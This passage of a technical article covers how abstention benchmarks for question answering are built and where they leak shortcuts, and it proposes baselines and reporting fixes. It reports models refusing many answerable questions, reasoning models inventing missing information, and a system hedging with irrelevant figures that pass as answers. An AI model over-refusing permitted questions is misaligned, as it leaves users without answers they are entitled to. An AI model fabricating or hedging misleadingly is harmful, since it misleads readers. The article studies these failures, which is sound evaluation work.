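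The prompt may have encouraged some of the wrongful refusals. It lists seven refusal codes and tells the model to answer only if the passages fully support the answer. *DeclineCraft* tried this prompt on a sample of its own questions, with one retrieved passage each. Models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With *DeclineCraft*'s own prompt, which lets models use what they remember, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable ones. This comparison exaggerates the first prompt's fault, because more than half of the answerable questions came without the passage that held the answer, and declining those was correct under that prompt's instructions.

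*RefusalBench* edits both its answerable and unanswerable items, so a program can't identify the unanswerable ones by spotting a sentence that a language model added. Counting passages shouldn't help either.

Other cues could remain. A high-intensity edit may add more text than a low-intensity one. An opinion question, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful, may be recognizable from its wording alone. The reviewers checked whether each edit worked as intended, which would not reveal a difference in length or vocabulary between the two groups as a whole.

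### AbstentionBench: the final question alone

*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Most of these datasets already existed, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The three new ones come from GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the maths parts of MMLU (a broad set of exam questions).

Kirichenko and colleagues select problems that have some text before the final question. They keep each original as the answerable version and make an unanswerable copy by deleting everything before that question. For example, the original might be "A farmer has 12 hens. Each hen lays 5 eggs a week. How many eggs does she collect in a week?" The unanswerable version would be only the last sentence.

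This construction seems to allow a shortcut similar to the empty-context one. Every answerable version has text before the question, and no unanswerable version does. A program that abstained whenever a problem began with its final question should almost always be right, except when it misjudged where the question began. A rule based only on length would be less accurate, because some complete problems are short, but it would probably still do well. MuSiQue also pairs answerable and unanswerable versions, but it gives both 20 paragraphs.

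Kirichenko and colleagues' results describe how models respond and don't test how well length or missing text predicts the label. They also give no reason to think that models exploit the cue. If anything, the frequent failures to abstain suggest that the models made little use of it.

The cue also partly overlaps with the skill under test, since a model should notice that the question about the eggs has no numbers and an unexplained "she". But success on such items may be weak evidence that a model can handle harder cases, such as a problem that gives the number of hens but not how many eggs each one lays.

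The tests covered 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Across the whole benchmark, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made them worse at it. Two models trained this way did 24% worse on average than the versions they were built from. The drop also appeared in maths and science, which such training targets. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention.

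*DeclineCraft* offers a partial comparison with newer models. It tested 13 models whose reasoning can be turned on or off. When they answered without a search, turning reasoning on lowered their average abstention rate by 14 percentage points. But more than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and if denials counted as abstentions, the average would have risen by 1.9 points. With one search, reasoning made almost no difference on average. Denials probably don't explain the drop on the truncated maths problems, because those problems rarely name anything whose existence a model could deny.

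### Puzzles with one example missing

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) removes much less text. It uses 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and asks the solver to translate new ones. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"). Two of the questions need that word, so deleting the example should make both unanswerable.

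To find such examples, Majmudar and Filatova count how many questions each deletion would damage. If *S<sub>j</sub>* is the set of words that appear only in example *j*, and *W<sub>r</sub>* is the set of words in question *r* and its answer, the score is

$$D_Q(j) = \left|\{\,r : W_r \cap S_j \neq \emptyset\,\}\right|$$

They delete the example with the highest score. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one deletion damages a question. They also make a version of each puzzle with a random example deleted.

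The puzzles have between 6 and 38 examples, so a program that sees only one version of a puzzle can hardly tell from its length that an example is missing. It might do better by looking for words in the question that appear in none of the remaining examples, because the labels themselves come from matching words. It would still make mistakes, since it can't see the answers and an intact puzzle may also ask about new word forms.

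Models were told in the prompt to write "N/A" for any question they could not answer from the examples. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2, Gemini 3 Flash on 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. Excluding puzzles on which the models had also abstained in the original version, the counts were 0, 2 and 21. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so its abstentions were unrelated to the damage. However, these counts are of whole puzzles, and a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions, so a model that declined only those questions may not have been counted as abstaining. The models also rarely abstained when Majmudar and Filatova removed all the examples.

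Deleting a single example makes an unsolvable puzzle harder to spot than deleting everything does. But it is also less certain that the puzzle is unsolvable, because a solver may be able to work out a missing word from parts of other words. When Majmudar and Filatova showed the three models the answers and asked whether each puzzle was still solvable, Gemini judged 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23. The models may also have memorized some answers, since the puzzles date from 2010 to 2025 and their answers are public. Gemini's score on the Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the deletion of an example that Gemini had judged essential.

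## How to find and prevent shortcuts in an abstention benchmark

A benchmark's builder can find most of the cues described so far before release by checking whether programs that can't understand the items can still identify the unanswerable questions.

### Baselines that cannot understand the item

A partial-input baseline is a program that gets only part of each item. Researchers have used such baselines for years in natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence is true, false or undetermined given another. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the second sentence alone. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, a large dataset where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. Crowdworkers had written the second sentences to fit a given label, and they tended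 to use words like "nobody" when they needed a false one.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the idea to questions about passages. They replaced the real passages with uninformative ones and retrained existing models. On one task in bAbI, a set of artificial tasks, one model got 91% right, compared to 93% when it had the real passages. They recommend publishing such baselines with every new dataset, and suspect that researchers leave them out because unfavourable results make a paper harder to publish.

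In an abstention benchmark, the baseline has to predict whether each question is answerable. Six baselines cover most of the known cues:

| Baseline | What the program sees | A cue it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness | Whether the passage field is blank | MTRAGEval's blank fields |
| Passage count | The number of passages | Distractors added to one group only |
| Total length | The number of words in the item | The text deleted from AbstentionBench's maths problems |
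| Word overlap | The share of the question's words that occur in the passages | Random passages on another subject |
| Question only | The question | DeclineCraft's unfamiliar item names |
| Passages only | The passages | The repeated passage in Setiawan's answerable items |

The first four need little more than a threshold. The other two need a trained classifier, and all items about the same document should go in the same half of the data, training or test, so the classifier can't just memorize names. The best measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the program's accuracy on answerable items and its accuracy on unanswerable items. Guessing scores 50% on it regardless of how many items are unanswerable.

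Zhang and colleagues ran several of these baselines on SQuAD 2.0 and on RepLiQA, a set of questions about fictional documents. The table shows the baselines' balanced accuracy next to that of classifiers trained on a language model's activations.

| What the classifier sees | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the question | 54.3% | 90.5% |
| The number of words in the question and the passage | 52.7% | 95.3% |
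| Activations of Qwen2.5-7B | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Activations of Gemma-2-9B | 86.7% | 86.8% |

On RepLiQA, counting words works better than using either language model's activations. Without the baselines, the 91.6% would look like good evidence that Qwen's activations reflect whether the passage holds the answer. On SQuAD 2.0, the baselines do little better than guessing, so a similar result there is much stronger evidence.

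A low baseline score can also mean the baseline is weak. Zhang and colleagues trained their SQuAD classifiers on only 48 articles, using simple word features. Asai and Choi's question-only classifier reached 63.0% on the same dataset, so the questions do contain some cues. A builder should therefore use the strongest classifier available, which today is probably a language model fine-tuned on the partial items.

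Questions written by language models need the same checks. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the SNLI test on sentences written by language models, and classifiers that saw only the second sentence again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI's human-written ones. The models seem to leave similar cues, so using several models to write the questions may not remove them.

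### Removing a cue without creating another

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the items a baseline got right can create a new cue. In SQuAD 2.0's training data, for example, 89% of the questions containing "never" are unanswerable, compared with a third of questions overall. If a builder deleted all of those unanswerable questions, every remaining question containing "never" would be answerable, so the word would become a cue for answerability.

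"Never" stops being a cue only when it is as common among answerable questions as among unanswerable ones. For every 100 questions with the word, the builder could keep the 11 answerable ones and only five or six of the 89 unanswerable ones. This takes little work, but it discards most of the questions that test negation. Gururangan and colleagues prefer balancing a cue across the labels to eliminating it, which here would mean writing more answerable questions with "never".

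The six baselines can find only the cues they were designed to isolate. Another check is to train a classifier on whole items from the benchmark and test it on a different dataset. When Lavi and colleagues did this with several datasets, their classifier's performance fell by an average of 30.2%. A large drop may mean that the classifier relied on cues peculiar to one dataset, but it could also mean that questions in the two datasets are unanswerable for different reasons, so a drop is grounds for suspicion but not proof of a shortcut.

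### Matching the distractors

Adding distractors to the unanswerable questions, as Bondarenko and colleagues recommend for MTRAGEval, creates a new shortcut if the answerable questions get none.

Suppose a test has six answerable items with two reference passages each, and four unanswerable items with none. The annotators trimmed the reference passages to about 60 words, while search results are about 200 words long.

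| Version | Answerable items | Unanswerable items | A rule that gets all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Two reference passages | Nothing | Abstain if the field is empty |
| Distractors for unanswerable items only | Two reference passages | Five search results | Abstain if there are five passages |
| Five passages for every item | Two reference passages, then three search results | Five search results | Abstain if the first passage has over 100 words |
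| Five untrimmed passages in random order | Two reference passages and three search results | Five search results | None based on count, length or order |

In the second version, the empty-context shortcut fails, but counting passages works just as well. The third version gives every question the same number of passages, but the reference passages are still recognisable by their length and position. In the last version, the builder uses the reference passages as they appear in the search index and shuffles all five passages. A rule based on count, length or order should now do no better than answering every question, which scores six out of ten.

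The distractors for answerable and unanswerable items should come from the same search system, run in the same way. If a keyword search supplies one group and a neural network the other, a classifier may learn to tell the two kinds of result apart. Any filter also has to apply to both groups. For example, a builder who rejects passages that mention a certain name from unanswerable items should reject similar passages from the distractors of answerable items.

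*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) builds test questions from a company's existing search index and warns of a related risk, that results may be biased if the tested systems use the same index and similar retrieval models. Drawing distractors from two or three search systems, in the same proportions for both groups, would reduce the dependence on any one of them.

Answerable items should include all of their reference passages, even those the search missed. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* that for questions needing several facts, a search finds at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it finds all of them. An item with only some of the facts may be unanswerable even though it is labeled answerable.

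Differences in word overlap between answerable and unanswerable items are hard to remove. A passage that answers a question tends to use its words, so the best passage in an answerable item will usually share more words with the question than the best passage in an unanswerable one. A builder can narrow the gap by favouring unanswerable questions whose search results match them closely, or by pairing items as MuSiQue does. But the word-overlap baseline will probably stay somewhat above 50%, so it would be reasonable to publish its score and judge models by how far they exceed it.

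### Distractors that contain the answer

A better search is more likely to find an answer that the annotators missed, which leaves the item wrongly labelled unanswerable. These errors favour models that are too cautious, because a model that reads carefully and gives the answer loses points, while one that refuses every question does not.

Annotators rarely mark every useful passage. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports, and checked 195 claims from 20 of its answers. Reference passages supported 24% of the claims, and another 55% had support in retrieved passages that the annotators had not marked. *MARO* chose these answers from cases where the system was more complete than a simpler one, so the 55% may be unusually high. The questions were answerable, so the gaps in annotation did not make their labels wrong. But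 if annotators miss every relevant passage for an answerable question, it will be labelled unanswerable.

How much checking a label needs depends on what it means. Confirming that a collection doesn't contain the answer to a question would require searching all of it, and the Korean reports contain 142,595 indexed blocks of text. Khoeurn and colleagues wrote down why each of their ten unanswerable questions was unanswerable and how they had searched. A professor then reviewed all 100 questions in the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that the search notes are not proof.

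A person can confirm that five supplied passages don't answer a question by reading only those five. Giving five distractors to each of MTRAGEval's 97 unanswerable questions would produce 485 question-passage pairs. At two minutes a pair, one person could check them in about 16 hours, plus some time to check whether several passages together give the answer. That is practical for a benchmark of this size, but not for one with tens of thousands of items.

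Language models can do a first pass cheaply. Bondarenko and colleagues used several to check MTRAGEval's reference answers against the passages, and found that a notable number were misleading or wrong. One answer confused the retention times of two IBM products. They warn that such checks can introduce systematic biases. For example, a model that checks the labels and is also evaluated on the benchmark may have approved labels that match its own errors.

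A sensible compromise is to have several models flag suspicious pairs and a person read those, along with a random sample of the rest. The sample helps estimate how often the models miss an answer. If a person reads 100 unflagged pairs and finds no answer in any of them, the true error rate among unflagged pairs could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. When a distractor contains the answer, the builder can replace it with the next search result.

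Some questions are flawed. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found problems with up to 30% of the examples in three reading datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. A crowdworker wrote one SQuAD 2.0 question, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing "is" to "isn't". A model that declines to answer it may do so because the question makes no sense, rather than because the answer is missing.

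A benchmark also needs a rule for labelling questions that have only partial answers. According to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), about 14.7% of a sample of Natural Questions queries had only partial answers and were labelled unanswerable. A separate label for partial answers, such as the one in MTRAGEval, avoids penalising a model for giving the part it found.

### Reporting two abstention rates

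The abstention rate on unanswerable questions is easy to misread without the rate on answerable ones. *PeerQA* (2025), a set of reviewers' questions about scientific papers, gives results for both groups. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 judged questions unanswerable when given different amounts of the paper.

| Text supplied | Unanswerable questions (112) | Answerable questions (383) | Difference |
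|---|---|---|---|
| 10 passages | 74% | 60% | 14 points |
| 20 passages | 88% | 75% | 13 points |
| 50 passages | 84% | 82% | 2 points |
| 100 passages | 81% | 82% | −1 point |
| Full paper | 57% | 44% | 13 points |

The model distinguishes between the two groups of questions equally well with 20 passages and with the full paper, but hardly at all with 50 or 100 passages. Its first-column results are best with 20 passages and worst with the full paper only because it rejects more questions of every kind when given 20 passages.

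Some rejections of answerable questions may have been correct, because ten passages can miss the answer. But the model also rejected 55% of answerable questions when it had exactly the right passages. *PeerQA* leaves the unanswerable column blank for the test with the right passages, since unanswerable questions have none to supply. Leaving it blank is better than running the model on an empty context and reporting the result as if it were comparable.

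A benchmark may also need more than two categories of response. Khoeurn and colleagues distinguish a clean refusal from a hedge, which admits that the evidence is missing but then offers something else. When asked for a city's 2024 budget for on-demand buses, their system replied that the figure was not stated, then described general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020, which a reader could easily mistake for an answer.

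In each of three runs, the system hedged on seven to nine of the ten unanswerable questions and never refused cleanly. Its abstention rate is therefore 0% if hedges don't count and 70–90% if they do. The choice of judge also matters. A language model judging whether responses were refusals agreed with human reviewers in only 45 of 80 cases. A simple rule that looked for set phrases in short responses agreed in 67.

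### How the mix of items decides a ranking

Khoeurn and colleagues compared their system, MARO, with a plain RAG system that searches once and writes one answer. They also tested two simplified versions of MARO, without its planning and checking steps. A language model scored the correctness of each response from 0 to 2, and a clean refusal of an unanswerable question could earn full marks.

The table shows each system's lead over plain RAG, averaged over three runs. The third and last columns are calculated from the published figures.

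| System | 90 answerable questions | 10 unanswerable questions | All 100 | Share of unanswerable questions at which it ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARO | +0.14 | −0.67 | +0.06 | 17% |
| Simplified, with text search only | +0.10 | −1.27 | −0.04 | 7% |
| Simplified, with a knowledge graph | +0.09 | −0.94 | −0.01 | 9% |

Both simplified systems did better than plain RAG on the answerable questions but slightly worse when the ten unanswerable ones were included. Plain RAG refused all ten in every run.

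The last column follows from a short calculation. Suppose that one system leads by *a* on answerable questions and trails by *b* on unanswerable ones. If a share *p* of the questions is unanswerable, its overall lead is

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

which is zero when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the systems kept these average scores, all three would beat plain RAG with MTRAGEval's training mix of 6.5% unanswerable questions, and all three would lose to it with the test mix of 22.6%.

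Benchmark builders choose very different mixes of answerable and unanswerable questions. Banerjee and colleagues removed all 301 unanswerable questions from one dataset, then tested commercial models on 50 questions from another, 12 of them unanswerable. Any mix can be defended, but an overall score depends on the mix as well as on the system. Reporting separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions lets readers weight them by the mix they expect in practice.

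The reversals in *MARO* are small and could be due to chance. Of the six differences from plain RAG in the second and fourth columns, only MARO's lead on the answerable questions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Ten unanswerable questions are also too few to measure an abstention rate well. Even ten refusals out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as 72%, while 100 out of 100 would raise that lower limit to 96%.

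Plain RAG refused every unanswerable question, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. Khoeurn and colleagues partly blame its strict instruction to refuse, since about half of these refusals came when it had retrieved at least one reference passage. But it had retrieved all of the reference passages in only one such case per run, so many of the other refusals may have been the right response to incomplete evidence. To separate retrieval failures from unwarranted refusals, a benchmark should record whether the supplied passages contain the answer, as well as whether the collection does.

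### Why some empty items are worth keeping

A benchmark can still include empty contexts, because searches sometimes return nothing. This can happen when a search returns only passages above a minimum similarity score, or when it is restricted to certain dates or to files that the user has permission to open. A system needs to handle these cases, and a fixed rule does so more reliably than any of the three models that Bondarenko and colleagues ran without one.

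Using empty items to test bare models is also fine, as is giving a system credit for its rule, but the resulting score does not measure reading comprehension.

Reporting results separately for questions with empty contexts and questions with distractors prevents that mistake. Suppose a benchmark's unanswerable questions are split evenly between the two. A system that always abstains when the context is empty, but abstains on only 20% of the questions with distractors, has a combined abstention rate of 60%. That rate understates its reliability when a search returns nothing and overstates it when a search returns the wrong text. A ranking meant to measure reading should use only the questions with passages. One meant to measure whole systems could include those with empty contexts, ideally in proportion to how often real searches return nothing.

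A builder can also add items that have an empty context field but don't call for abstention. MTRAG includes conversational turns of this kind, such as "Thank you". A question that an earlier turn has already answered could also work. With a few such items in the test, a system would have to read at least the conversation before deciding to abstain.
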